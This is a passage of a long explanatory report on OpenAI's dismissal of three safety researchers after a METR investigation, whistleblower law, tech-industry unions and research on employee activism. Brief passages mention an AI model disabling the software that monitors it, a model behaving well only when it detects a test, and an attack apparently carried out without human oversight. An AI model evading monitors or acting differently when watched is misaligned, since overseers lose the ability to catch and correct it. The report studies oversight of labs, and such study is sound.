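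Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. Balesni also worked on the company's investigation. Both men studied how to keep models monitorable, meaning that researchers can catch bad behaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. Wang, a programme manager, helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

METR thinks outside investigators need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts and interview staff to be thorough, The Decoder reported. Employees who answer their questions have to judge how much to reveal. For example, if an evaluator asks why a new model's written reasoning has become less informative, a useful answer might describe how the company built the model, which its competitors would like to know. But if the employee refuses to answer, the evaluator may miss the cause of a dangerous failure.

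On 12 September Altman publicly promised to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. OpenAI dismissed the three researchers less than three weeks later.

### What each side says

The *Wall Street Journal* reported the dismissals on 1 October. OpenAI said at the time that the employees had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

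On 8 October Korbak and colleagues published a four-page letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two of its advisory bodies. They denied leaking to The Information, which had reported on 1 September that a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model raised security concerns. They argued that they had no reason to leak the story, because it undermined their attempt to get several companies to agree on limits for models that nobody can monitor.

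OpenAI replied the next day that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but did not describe the violations. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

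Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety called him to a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He said talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI told him verbally, but not in writing, that it had dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR.

Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had received permission to use the account for recruiting, and she says she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it. IT did not, and the executive's messages kept appearing among her own. She says she opened a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

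Balesni had been working with people outside OpenAI on shared commitments to keep models monitorable. The letter says this work was coordinated with board members and senior executives, and that he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired all three for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

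Later in October, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). The researchers say they never gave confidential OpenAI information to anyone outside the company.

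### What the evidence can settle

| Disputed point | OpenAI's public position | The researchers' position | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling of information | They broke clear policies | They followed the company's norms at the time | The written policies and the investigation's findings |
| Korbak's contact with METR | Not given as a reason | OpenAI told him it was the reason | Records of the dismissal meeting and his messages to METR |
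| The executive's email | No details given | Wang had permission and opened one message by accident | IT requests and access logs |
| The chats with Greenblatt | No details given | They shared nothing confidential | Any surviving messages, and Greenblatt's account |

METR's report confirms that OpenAI invited investigators into its offices and let them publish. Someone at the company had to talk to them, and the researchers' letter and Forlini both identify Korbak as the technical contact. It is therefore unlikely that contact with METR was itself forbidden, though this doesn't show that everything Korbak told METR was allowed.

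The Signal chats are also ambiguous. Many people who work on security turn on disappearing messages out of habit, and Greenblatt had been inside OpenAI as one of METR's investigators. But a company has good reason to want a record of what its staff tell outsiders during an investigation, especially when Congress is asking questions about the same incident. Disappearing messages also remove evidence that might have cleared the researchers.

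The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. The researchers do not deny sharing material with people outside OpenAI, but they say it was not confidential. They defend their conduct mainly by citing the "norms" of the time, and add that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation. OpenAI calls those policies clear. Employees could follow their team's habits and still break a written rule, particularly if their managers had never enforced it.

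Even if the researchers broke a rule, OpenAI may have enforced it because of their views on safety. To test that, outsiders would need to know how the company treated employees who made similar mistakes while working on other things, such as advertising. OpenAI has not published anything that would allow the comparison.

The dispute resembles an earlier one over Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in April 2024. He said the company had accused him of leaking because he shared a safety document with three outside researchers, and that he had checked it for sensitive material first. OpenAI denied that the security concerns he had raised led to his dismissal. *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws*, a February 2026 press release from the campaign group Demand Progress, cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had fired a safety executive after she warned about a planned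 "adult mode" for ChatGPT. These cases make it understandable to suspect a pattern, but the motive for each dismissal is disputed.

### How colleagues reacted

Forlini reports that OpenAI employees were still debating the dismissals. Different versions of events were circulating, including a rumour about a shared memo to the board. The researchers say OpenAI never raised that allegation with them, so they had no chance to answer it.

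They wrote that the abrupt dismissals, and how OpenAI had communicated them, were making former colleagues afraid to speak. If conduct that was normal in September could get someone fired in October, they argued, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". Wang wrote more bluntly on X, "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next".

The evidence for this chilling effect comes mostly from the people OpenAI dismissed. The claim is hard to check because employees who are afraid to speak will not usually tell a reporter so under their own names. In November, OpenAI employees described their doubts about unreleased models to Mills, but only anonymously. So staff were still voicing disagreement, though they may have become more careful about where they did it.

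The researchers ended their letter with "OpenAI is nothing without its people", the sentence that hundreds of colleagues posted when the board removed Altman in 2023. The response this time was much weaker. News reports from October describe arguments among staff, but no mass petition or threat to resign. Unlike in 2023, employees did not fear for their shares and had no mass job offer. They also could not easily judge the case because OpenAI kept the details private.

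In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring outside safety auditors into the company, and to avoid changes that would make its models harder to monitor. They also wanted clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations. They did not ask for their jobs back. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or limit what evaluators could see.

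### The letter from House Democrats

Critics outside the company reacted faster. On the day the news broke, *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (Common Dreams, 2026) quoted a campaigner who contrasted Altman's calls for a slower pace with the dismissal of people "hired to keep us safe".

On 29 October, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about the "apparent whistleblowers". They asked him to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. They also asked what the three had shared and with whom, why that justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies. Constantin reports that the letter contained 11 sets of questions and gave OpenAI until 13 November to answer.

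The lawmakers connected the dismissals with an earlier warning. Citing the *New York Times*, they wrote that months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees had told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI had left this out of its reply to an earlier letter from Casar. Constantin's report does not identify the two employees, so the warning is not evidence that OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang or Balesni for giving it.

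According to the lawmakers, OpenAI had by then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. They asked it to continue the pause until independent oversight was in place. On the day of their letter, the company announced that in a test replaying the Hugging Face attack, its new monitoring system had raised the alarm more than 30 hours ahead. The announcement addresses part of the concern about monitoring but not the questions about the dismissals.

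OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply to the lawmakers by early December. It did not have to answer, because a letter from members of the minority party is not a subpoena. News coverage of the dispute in October does not mention a lawsuit, a settlement or a new policy on contact with evaluators.

### Whether whistleblower law covers talking to an evaluator

Two California laws and a federal bill are the most relevant to the case. All three protect people who reasonably believe what they report, even if it turns out to be wrong.

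| | California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | California's SB 53 | Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees generally | Frontier developers' employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees and contractors |
| What they must report | A breach of a law or regulation | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of federal law involving AI, a failure to deal with a substantial and specific public danger, or a security lapse that could allow theft of the technology |
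| Whom they can tell | A government agency, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with power to investigate or correct it | Federal regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or people with suitable authority inside the company |
| Whether a private evaluator counts | No | No | No |
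| Status | In force | In force since January 2026 | A bill |

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill in May 2025 with support from both parties, and House members introduced a matching version. Congress does not appear to have passed either. If neither passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill.

If an OpenAI researcher finds that a model has learned to disable the software monitoring it, and reasonably believes that this creates a danger of catastrophe, SB 53 protects the researcher for telling a manager or the attorney general, but not for telling METR. This is so even if METR is already on site at OpenAI's invitation and understands the problem better than the attorney general's staff would.

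Korbak's lawyers could argue that OpenAI had made METR part of its own investigation, so telling METR was like telling the company. Both California laws make this argument difficult, because they protect reports to a colleague with power to investigate, and METR's investigators were not OpenAI employees.

The researchers might have a stronger case if they relied on what they said inside the company. Balesni discussed monitorability with board members and top executives. If he warned them of a danger or a legal violation covered by the California laws, OpenAI could not lawfully dismiss him for the warning. It could still dismiss him for giving secrets to outsiders, so the case would depend on OpenAI's real reason for dismissing him.

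California law makes it easier for employees to win on that question. They must first show that a protected report probably contributed to their dismissal. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway for a legitimate reason. A lawsuit that reached that stage would force OpenAI to explain the investigation it has so far kept private.

Legal protection may also depend on what the employee is warning about. No law requires a company to build models whose reasoning people can read, so an employee who objects only that monitorability is getting worse may not be reporting a breach of anything. SB 53 covers dangers that are not otherwise illegal, but only if they arise from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The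 incident must also involve certain kinds of behaviour, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model escaping its developer's control. The Hugging Face attack resembles both, though nobody has reported harm on that scale. An employee could argue that it showed what a more capable model might do.

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state (Fortune, 2025). An employee who believes that OpenAI has broken its framework or concealed an incident can therefore report a breach of the law without proving that a catastrophe is likely. Because SB 53 is a state law, section 1102.5 also protects employees outside the safety teams who report such breaches.

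Federal protection for concerted activity would probably not have covered the conversations with METR, which were about public safety. It might cover current employees who jointly ask OpenAI for clearer rules on contacting evaluators, because a rule that people can be fired for breaking is a working condition.

Legislators could close the gap by adding approved evaluators to the people employees may safely tell. They would need to decide who approves the evaluators, since otherwise anyone could set up an organisation, call it an evaluator and collect trade secrets. OpenAI could act sooner by stating in its agreements with METR that staff may answer certain questions without risking their jobs.

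### What a union contract would have changed

In California, an employer can generally dismiss an employee at any time, for any reason that is not illegal. To win in court, the researchers would therefore have to prove something like retaliation, and OpenAI would not have to show that they did anything wrong.

Most American union contracts reverse this by requiring just cause for dismissal. The employer has to show that the employee broke a reasonable rule they knew about, and that dismissal was a fair punishment. Employees can contest a dismissal through a grievance procedure, a series of meetings between the union and management. If these fail, an independent arbitrator accepted by both sides usually makes a binding decision.

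An arbitrator would probably look at each of the three dismissals separately. Korbak could argue that he could not knowingly break a rule the company was still writing. A record of Wang's requests to IT would matter a great deal, because dismissal is a harsh penalty for opening one email and reporting it at once. Balesni could call as witnesses the managers who, by his account, knew what he was doing. OpenAI could produce the policies and messages behind its claim of repeated violations, and it might win some or all of the cases, because arbitrators often accept immediate dismissal for serious breaches of trust.

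The union would also have had a role before the decision. Under NLRB v. Weingarten (1975), unionised employees can ask for a representative at an interview they reasonably expect could lead to discipline. A union can also demand information it needs to judge a grievance, as the Supreme Court confirmed in NLRB v. Acme Industrial (1967). The researchers could have learned the full accusations this way, including any about the board memo. Since arbitration hearings are usually private, OpenAI could have presented sensitive evidence without publishing it.

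This protection would have suited Korbak better than whistleblower law. OpenAI would have had to justify the dismissal whatever the conversations were about, so he would not have needed to show that METR was a protected recipient or that he had reported a crime.

A union contract's protection would have limits. An arbitrator applies the contract and the company's reasonable rules, and so might uphold a clear ban on private chats with evaluators even if the ban was bad for safety. OpenAI would probably bargain for a clause that made any leak of model secrets grounds for dismissal. The contract would not normally cover supervisors. Arbitration can also take many months, and a researcher who won reinstatement might return with much less access to sensitive work.

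Staff could ask for some of this without a union. OpenAI could promise its safety researchers written reasons, a chance to respond and an independent appeal in their individual contracts. Employees would then have to enforce the promise themselves, probably at their own expense.

DeepMind's employees in London already have part of this protection by law. British workers with two years' service can challenge an unfair dismissal at an employment tribunal, and the qualifying period is due to fall to six months in January 2027. The employer must have a fair reason and follow a reasonable procedure. But tribunals rarely order an employer to take someone back, so a researcher who wins is much more likely to receive money than to return to the lab.

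## Organising among contractors and at other technology companies

DeepMind's London staff appear to be the only employees of a frontier lab who have formally applied for union recognition. Unions are growing elsewhere in the technology industry, but mostly among video game developers, university IT staff and contract workers. Some of those contractors help to train AI models. They complain mainly about low pay, sudden layoffs and the effect of the work on their health.

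### The Alphabet Workers Union

Google employees in the United States announced the Alphabet Workers Union in January 2021, after more than a year of organising in secret. It belongs to the Communications Workers of America (CWA), which is separate from Britain's CWU. Fortune (2021) reported that the new union would admit contractors as well as direct employees. Contractors have made up most of Alphabet's workforce since 2018, according to The Nation (2025).

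Members of the Alphabet Workers Union pay 1% of their annual compensation. That is about $3,000 a year for many engineers and $400 or less for many contractors, according to the union's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The union calls its approach "pre-majority" organising, meaning it collects dues, hires staff and runs campaigns without first winning recognition. It has no right to bargain for Google's own employees.

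The Alphabet Workers Union had over 1,300 members in the United States and Canada in 2025, according to its job advertisement *Organizing Director*. It had about 1,200 in October 2022, so it hardly grew during years of repeated layoffs. Google has more than 190,000 employees worldwide, according to KQED's *4,500 Google Employees Demand Job Security Amid Big Tech Layoffs* (2026).

Many more people sign the union's petitions than belong to the union. Its job security petition launched in January 2025 with about 400 signatures and had 4,500 by July 2026, when members took it to Sundar Pichai's office. The petition asks Google to guarantee minimum severance pay and to offer voluntary exit packages before any compulsory layoffs. Staff also want to be able to take severance as paid leave, which would give people on work visas longer to find a new employer. They also want an end to quotas in performance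 ratings, though Google denies forcing ratings into a fixed distribution, according to TechSpot's *Over 4,500 Google workers demand layoff protections* (2026).

Google has offered voluntary exit packages to more than 70,000 employees since the campaign began. The Alphabet Workers Union's *Googlers for Job Security* (2026) presents this as a success and says Pichai introduced the packages after listening to employees. The first large offer came only three weeks after the petition started, so Google may already have been planning it. Buyouts also suit a company that wants to shrink without the bad publicity of compulsory layoffs. The petition may have encouraged Google to extend the offers, but in July 2026 the union was still asking for guaranteed severance and an end to quotas.

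About 1,000 people signed the April 2026 letter against classified military work, less than a quarter of the number who signed the job security petition. This comparison overstates the petition's relative support, because it had eighteen months to collect names and the letter had little more than a week. Still, organisers can use job security to reach colleagues who do not object to working with the Pentagon.

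### Making Google bargain with contractors

The Alphabet Workers Union has won formal recognition only for small groups of contractors. The first were subcontractors at Google Fiber, the company's internet service, in 2022. In later cases the union has argued that Google is a joint employer, meaning a company with enough control over another firm's workers that it must bargain with them too.

In April 2023, workers who managed content for YouTube Music through the outsourcing company Cognizant voted 41–0 to join the union. The National Labor Relations Board ruled in January 2024 that Google had broken the law by refusing to negotiate with them, Insurance Journal (2024) reported. About two months later, Cognizant told the 43 people on the team that their jobs were ending, while some of them were speaking at an Austin city council meeting. Google said that its contract with Cognizant had expired.

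A group of writers employed by the consulting firm Accenture has lasted longer. They began organising in June 2023 after being asked to handle obscene prompts for Bard, Google's first chatbot. Accenture announced job cuts on the team the next month, and one writer told Fortune (2023) that the decision "feels retaliatory". The writers voted for the union anyway. In December 2024 they became the union's first group to secure a contract, according to NABET-CWA's *Alphabet Workers Applaud NLRB's Decision to Hold Google Accountable*. The agreement, which Accenture signed but Google did not, covers about 25 people, guarantees remote work and bans software that records what employees type.

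On 8 April 2026 the Board ordered Google to bargain as well. The NLRB's *Accenture d/b/a Accenture Flex and Google, LLC* (2026) rests on the narrow ground that Google could not reopen an argument it had lost earlier in the case. Two of the three members noted that they had not taken part in that earlier stage, so the order is weak evidence of how they would decide a new joint-employer dispute. The Board also declined to make Google compensate the writers for the delay, over the third member's objection.

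Google said it did not object to the writers having a union but was not their employer (Smith, 2026, *Google Will Appeal NLRB's Joint Employer Ruling*). The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Consolidation Order* (2026) then sent the case to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. By then, more than two years had passed since the NLRB certified the union, and Google had still not negotiated with it. DeepMind's staff in London should at least not face a dispute over who employs them, because they work for Google directly.

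### The raters who assessed Google's AI answers

Google also relies on contractors called raters, who judge an AI system's answers on qualities such as accuracy and safety. Google uses their judgements to improve its models' later answers. GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi, employed about 1,400 raters for Google in 2025, The Nation reported. *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025) reports that from 2023 the raters included "super raters", many of them writers and teachers with advanced degrees.

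The raters' working conditions were very different from those of Google's engineers. The Nation found that raters hired through staffing agencies earned about two-thirds of what their colleagues did. One rater had no paid time off or holiday pay for a year because he was classed as temporary. Another said she had been given harder projects without a meaningful pay rise, according to HR Grapevine (2025).

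By early 2024 some raters had begun organising with the Alphabet Workers Union, and more joined after a survey found problems with pay and conditions. In February 2025 Fortune (2025) reported a complaint to the National Labor Relations Board alleging that managers had illegally silenced raters who discussed their pay. That August, more than 200 contractors lost their jobs without warning.

Workers suspected that the firings were retaliation. A Google spokesperson replied that they were employed by GlobalLogic or its subcontractors, "not Alphabet" (Slashdot, *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions*, 2025). The firings may also have had a commercial motive. Internal documents seen by WIRED suggested that GlobalLogic was building an AI system that could automate the rating, and the company had cut hundreds of jobs earlier that year. To tell these explanations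 apart, outsiders would need to know whether union supporters were more likely than other raters to lose their jobs.

### The Kenyan workers who labelled data for OpenAI

OpenAI also used contractors. Fifty-one workers in Nairobi labelled material for ChatGPT in 2021 and 2022 through Sama, an outsourcing company. They earned less than $2 an hour reading descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could train a filter to recognise such content. Several later said that nobody had properly explained the work to them beforehand and that it had caused them lasting psychological harm.

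On 1 May 2023 about 150 people who had worked on ChatGPT, Facebook and TikTok through outsourcing companies voted in Nairobi to form the African Content Moderators Union. Employers did not have to recognise the union. Sama, which had employed the ChatGPT workers, had stopped working for OpenAI more than a year earlier, so they could not put pressure on OpenAI by refusing to label its data. Kenyan workers have since joined an international alliance of moderators' unions with workers from countries including Turkey and Colombia.

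### How contractors' demands differ from researchers'

Tahlia Kirk, one of the Accenture writers, said contractors "just want to have a say in their benefits and working conditions" (quoted in Alphabet Workers Union, 2026), while DeepMind's organisers asked for a say in how AI is developed and deployed.

| | Raters and data labellers | Lab researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Low wages and unpaid training | Rarely a complaint |
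| Job security | Layoffs have already happened, and some fear training their replacements | DeepMind staff want assurances before automation threatens their jobs |
| Harm from the work | Distress from reading violent or sexual material | Harm to other people from military use, surveillance or unsafe models |

AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), a report on American data workers, adds time pressure and a lack of mental-health protection to the contractors' complaints. It also discusses AI's risks to society, so contractors' concerns extend beyond their own conditions. Contractors' and researchers' demands overlap most on automation and on being able to refuse particular work without losing their jobs. For example, a writer may object to obscene prompts, and a researcher to a targeting system.

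The law is better suited to contractors' complaints about wages, layoffs and psychological harm at work, which are standard union subjects, than to lab employees' objections to military contracts. But contractors are much easier to replace than leading researchers. A lab can switch to another outsourcing company or let a contract expire, and it may soon be able to automate much of the work.

There is little evidence that DeepMind employees and contracted raters are organising together. The Alphabet Workers Union admits both groups, but the proposed bargaining unit at DeepMind covers only the lab's own employees. Google would find it hard to ignore a strike by DeepMind researchers for better rater pay, but British law generally does not protect strikes in support of another employer's workers.

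### Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic

Microsoft has by far the most union members of the three. About 4,000 of its workers have organised with the CWA, mostly at video game studios. In 2022, while seeking approval to buy the games company Activision Blizzard, Microsoft made a neutrality agreement with the union, promising not to oppose organising. The agreement made recognition much quicker than it has been for Google's contractors.

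Game testers at ZeniMax, a Microsoft subsidiary, negotiated what may be the first union protections on AI in the US technology industry. Under terms agreed in 2023, the company must tell the union when AI could affect members' work, and negotiate if asked. These terms are close to what DeepMind's staff want on automation, but they don't give the testers any say over which AI products Microsoft sells, or to whom.

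Union recognition has not protected Microsoft's workers from layoffs either. The CWA has accused the company of including more than 400 unionised studio employees in mass layoffs without negotiating, according to Law360's *CWA Says Microsoft Gutted Game Unions Without Negotiating*. The union asked the National Labor Relations Board to intervene.

Meta cut about 8,000 jobs, or 10% of its staff, in May 2026, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026). The Alphabet Workers Union's board responded by urging technology workers to organise, according to Wisconsin Bail Out the People Movement's *In Wake of Meta Layoffs, Alphabet Workers Union-CWA Calls on Tech Workers* (2026). The appeal came from a union at another company and does not show how many Meta employees wanted a union.

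There is even less evidence of organising at Anthropic. John Chadfield of the CWU said workers at other frontier labs were asking for help, but he did not name the labs or say how many people had called. The DeepMind organisers hoped that Anthropic's London staff would follow them, but that does not establish that anyone there has started a campaign.

The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026) is about guards at the California offices of several technology companies. The guards work for security firms such as Allied Universal, and their dispute was with those firms, though some news coverage could suggest otherwise.

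Layoffs are the best-documented reason for the new interest in unions. KQED reported in October that AI and immigration enforcement were also giving Silicon Valley's office workers reasons to organise. Some employees object to their company supplying immigration agencies, and others could lose the right to stay in the country if they lose their jobs. Workplace surveillance has been an issue too, as the Accenture writers' ban on keystroke logging shows.

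### Whether there is a trend

| Stage by late 2026 | Workers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised or certified | Microsoft, mainly game studios | About 4,000 |
| Recognised or certified | University of California technology staff | More than 2,000 |
| Recognised or certified | *New York Times* technology staff | More than 600 |
| Recognised or certified | Accenture writers working for Google | About 25 |
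| Active campaign | DeepMind, London | 1,000 to 1,200 in the proposed unit |
| Active campaign | Internet Archive | 80 of 124 US staff voted in favour |
| Active campaign | Alphabet Workers Union | More than 1,300 members, including contractors |
| Interest only | Staff at other frontier labs who contacted the CWU | Not published |
| Interest only | Meta | No count |

These figures cannot be meaningfully added, because some count members and others count everyone a union represents or hopes to represent. Wikimedia's US staff also won certification in September 2026. The Communications Workers of America says staff at the Internet Archive, a nonprofit digital library, asked for voluntary recognition in November. In Britain, Prospect has begun recruiting at Google under its access agreement.

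*US tech workers push back against AI and Big Tech*, an essay from Mitbestimmungsportal, a German website about employees' influence in companies, argues that American technology workers are increasingly joining unions. The CWA's figures give this some support. Its campaign for technology and games workers had organised about 3,000 people by 2022 and more than 7,000 by 2026. But the total is cumulative and may include people who have since lost their jobs. More than half of those counted are at Microsoft, which had agreed not to resist unionisation. Union membership in American computing jobs overall did not rise between 2024 and 2025.

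Technology unions have therefore grown modestly, mainly where employers cooperate or where staff do fairly conventional jobs. The numbers do not yet show a trend among the people who build frontier models, because DeepMind is only one case and nobody has counted the workers at other labs who are said to be interested. A second recognition application, particularly from a lab that Google does not own, would be much stronger evidence that the London campaign is spreading.

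## Whether employees can hold an AI lab to account

Research on technology workers suggests that a small group of employees can sometimes stop a project their company can easily give up, but seldom one it badly wants. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because most studies drew their cases from protests reported in newspapers, and none measured how often protests succeed.

### What the research found

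*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020), an early and fairly hopeful account, reviewed campaigns from 2013 to 2019 on autonomous weapons, AI safety and employers' decisions. Belfield credited their successes to a shared professional culture and a shortage of people with AI skills. Companies could not easily replace these people or keep their products running with only a few staff. The paper opens with a 2019 quotation from Demis Hassabis, who advised AI researchers to "vote with their feet". By 2026 researchers were leaving Hassabis's company, Google DeepMind, over its Pentagon contract, but their departures had not changed the contract.

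Belfield chose the campaigns as illustrations, so they can't show how often activism works. They include less successful ones, such as protests against contracts with US immigration agencies. Belfield also warned that staff could lose power if universities trained more AI specialists or if a larger workforce had less in common.

In *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (2022), Boag, Suresh and colleagues objected that Belfield used only a handful of examples and did not convincingly explain why some campaigns fail. They classified 150 actions over ethical issues from an online archive of press reports. Of these, 73 were letters and petitions and only 11 were protest strikes. They found no strike by a majority of a company's workers in the whole archive.

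But Boag and colleagues did not record whether each action worked, and they chose their three main case studies because those campaigns had succeeded. They mention failures only in passing. Hundreds of employees at the software site GitHub, for example, failed to end the company's contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement.

In 2017 and 2018, between 1% and 3% of a company's workers could sometimes win a dispute by attracting bad publicity. Companies then learned that they could wait for the publicity to pass. About 2% of OpenAI's staff signed the February 2026 letter on military AI, a share that might have been enough in 2018.

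Boag and colleagues also borrow a rule from the labour organiser Jane McAlevey, that the more an employer stands to lose from a concession, the more power workers need to win it. This fits the record at both labs, where staff got bans on criticism lifted but did not end military contracts.

Even a few employees can sometimes influence a company if they are in the right jobs. During the dispute over Project Maven, nine influential Google engineers refused to build an "air gap", a feature that separates government data from other computers. Google needed it to win secure government contracts. According to press reports, the feature was not very difficult to build and other engineers could have done it, so the nine probably mattered mainly because Google did not want to alienate them.

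Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, who created the archive, used it for *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (2024). JS Tan is the same organiser who described technology workers' declining bargaining power to Eric Blanc. Of more than 300 actions from 2010 to 2020, they identified 25 that involved AI, ten of which opposed particular contracts. They found the actions mainly by searching English-language news, and 58% of the actions in the archive took place at seven American companies.

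In Nedzhvetskaya and Tan's model, a worker or ethics specialist identifies a harm, managers decide what to do about it, and workers turn to collective action if they reject the decision. A news archive therefore misses complaints that managers dealt with quietly, which makes staff look less influential than they are. It also misses complaints that employees gave up on, which has the opposite effect.

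For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues questioned software engineers directly instead of relying on newspaper reports. They collected 115 survey responses in 2022 and interviewed 21 of the respondents. Military use was the most common worry, raised by 17 people. Participants volunteered, so the study cannot show how common such worries are, but it does include many failed attempts to act on them.

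One engineer refused to rush out an update to hospital software that might have endangered patients, and told a manager to fire him if necessary. Management reconsidered. Another turned down a contract on ethical grounds, but the company hired someone else. One interviewee thought ultimatums worked better when a group made them. However, only one of the 21 interviewees mentioned unions, and he had tried to organise alone. Debts, dependants and work visas all made it harder to object.

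One respondent's employer already let anyone decline software projects with a military use, the same right that DeepMind's staff want. So at least one company has found this right workable, though the study does not report how often people used it.

More recent research is less optimistic about protest. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) examined 43 disputes over AI systems, some of which the protesters lost. They drew the cases from a database of AI incidents, earlier studies and the news, and stopped adding cases when they were no longer learning anything new. Most of the protesters were students, patients, campaigners and others affected by the systems, rather than employees.

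Four of the disputes ended within a year. In each, the harm was immediate, someone was clearly responsible and the organisation had an easy alternative. The British government, for instance, could drop an algorithm that had marked down students' exam grades. Protesters did worse when they tried to prevent a future harm or threatened something very important to the organisation.

Pi and colleagues attribute the failure of protests against Project Nimbus partly to Google's contract with the Israeli government, which prevents the company from withdrawing its services. Google could let its Project Maven contract expire, but it had already given up that option with Nimbus by the time employees objected. Staff who want to influence such a contract therefore need to hear about it before the company signs.

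*The Future of Tech Labor* (Sum, Konvicka and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 44 organisers from 28 American workplaces. The researchers found that insecure jobs and fragmented workplaces made organising harder. They recruited partly through the Tech Workers Coalition, so they mostly reached committed activists. Three of the four researchers had been heavily involved in union campaigns, and the team left out some results that employers could have used against unions. The study is a better guide to the obstacles organisers face than to the effect organisers have on products.

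Employees who try to hold a lab to account are weakened considerably by colleagues who never organise. *A New Digital Divide?* (Miklian and Hoelscher, 2026) surveyed software developers in Silicon Valley. More than half of the 421 respondents regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, but 74% said they would build a feature that restricted certain freedoms, according to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026). The question about the feature was hypothetical, and frontier researchers have more choice of employer than most developers. Still, if an engineer refuses such work, a manager can probably find a colleague who will do it.

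### Why employees might notice and act first

The best argument for relying on employees is that they know the systems. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan call this "proximate knowledge" and give an example from 1986, when a group of computer scientists that included 14 AT&T employees wrote to President Reagan to warn that the software for his planned missile defence system would contain too many errors and be too hard to test. Politicians could not easily have worked this out for themselves.

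Contractors can notice problems too. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan describe data labellers who raised concerns after their employer asked them to tag photos of homes in which people were naked or changing clothes. The labellers suspected that the people did not know anyone was watching.

Employees can also act quickly. A researcher can refuse a task the afternoon it is assigned, while a regulator may need months to investigate and a legislature may need years to pass a law. A refusal is more effective if the company cannot easily hire someone else to do the work. Steinhorn reports that AI is changing so fast that a new DeepMind recruit might still be learning about one model when the next replaces it.

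But employees who see a problem early can't always stop it. Two employees reportedly warned OpenAI about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face attack, and the company did not act in time. Sofia Liguori told Steinhorn that AI regulation cannot succeed unless workers have the power to speak.

### How other checks compare

Boards, outside evaluators and regulators have powers that employees lack, but they usually know less about what is happening inside the lab.

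| | What they can learn | What they can block | What they can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | Problems in their own work, but little about classified uses | Nothing formally, though they can delay work by refusing it, striking or leaving | Their employment rights and contracts |
| Company board | What managers report and what directors ask to see | Products, contracts and the chief executive's appointment | Its own decisions, if investors and staff do not force it to retreat |
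| Outside evaluators | What the company shows them | Nothing, unless a law or contract makes their approval necessary | Only the terms of their agreement with the company |
| Regulators | What the law makes companies report, and what investigations uncover | Whatever the law allows | Fines and court orders |

A board seems to be the strongest check on a lab because its directors can overrule management, but that power is of limited use if they cannot win the support of the people they depend on, or do not want to use it. OpenAI's directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023, then reversed their decision when almost the entire staff threatened to leave. The directors of Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, answer to shareholders, and two founders hold most of the votes.

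Evaluators are more independent than employees, but they need employees to explain what they are looking at. If OpenAI's staff think Tomek Korbak lost his job for talking to METR, they may tell METR's investigators less next time, even if METR has the same formal access.

Regulators can force a company to act, but much of their information originates with employees. Suppose a tester finds that a model behaves well only when it detects a test, but the tester's manager decides the result is a fluke and leaves it out of the safety report. A regulator reading the report would see nothing wrong. The regulator could order a delay to protect the public, but only if the tester can safely tell them about the problem.

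Turner reached a similar conclusion after leaving DeepMind. Hassabis had once wanted safety guarantees that did not depend on trusting anyone, but settled for a say in Google's decisions. Turner argues that this influence produced no binding limits on the Pentagon deal, and that society cannot rely on well-meaning people to stand firm. Turner would rather have binding contracts, independent auditors, review bodies that nobody can quietly dissolve and, eventually, legislation.

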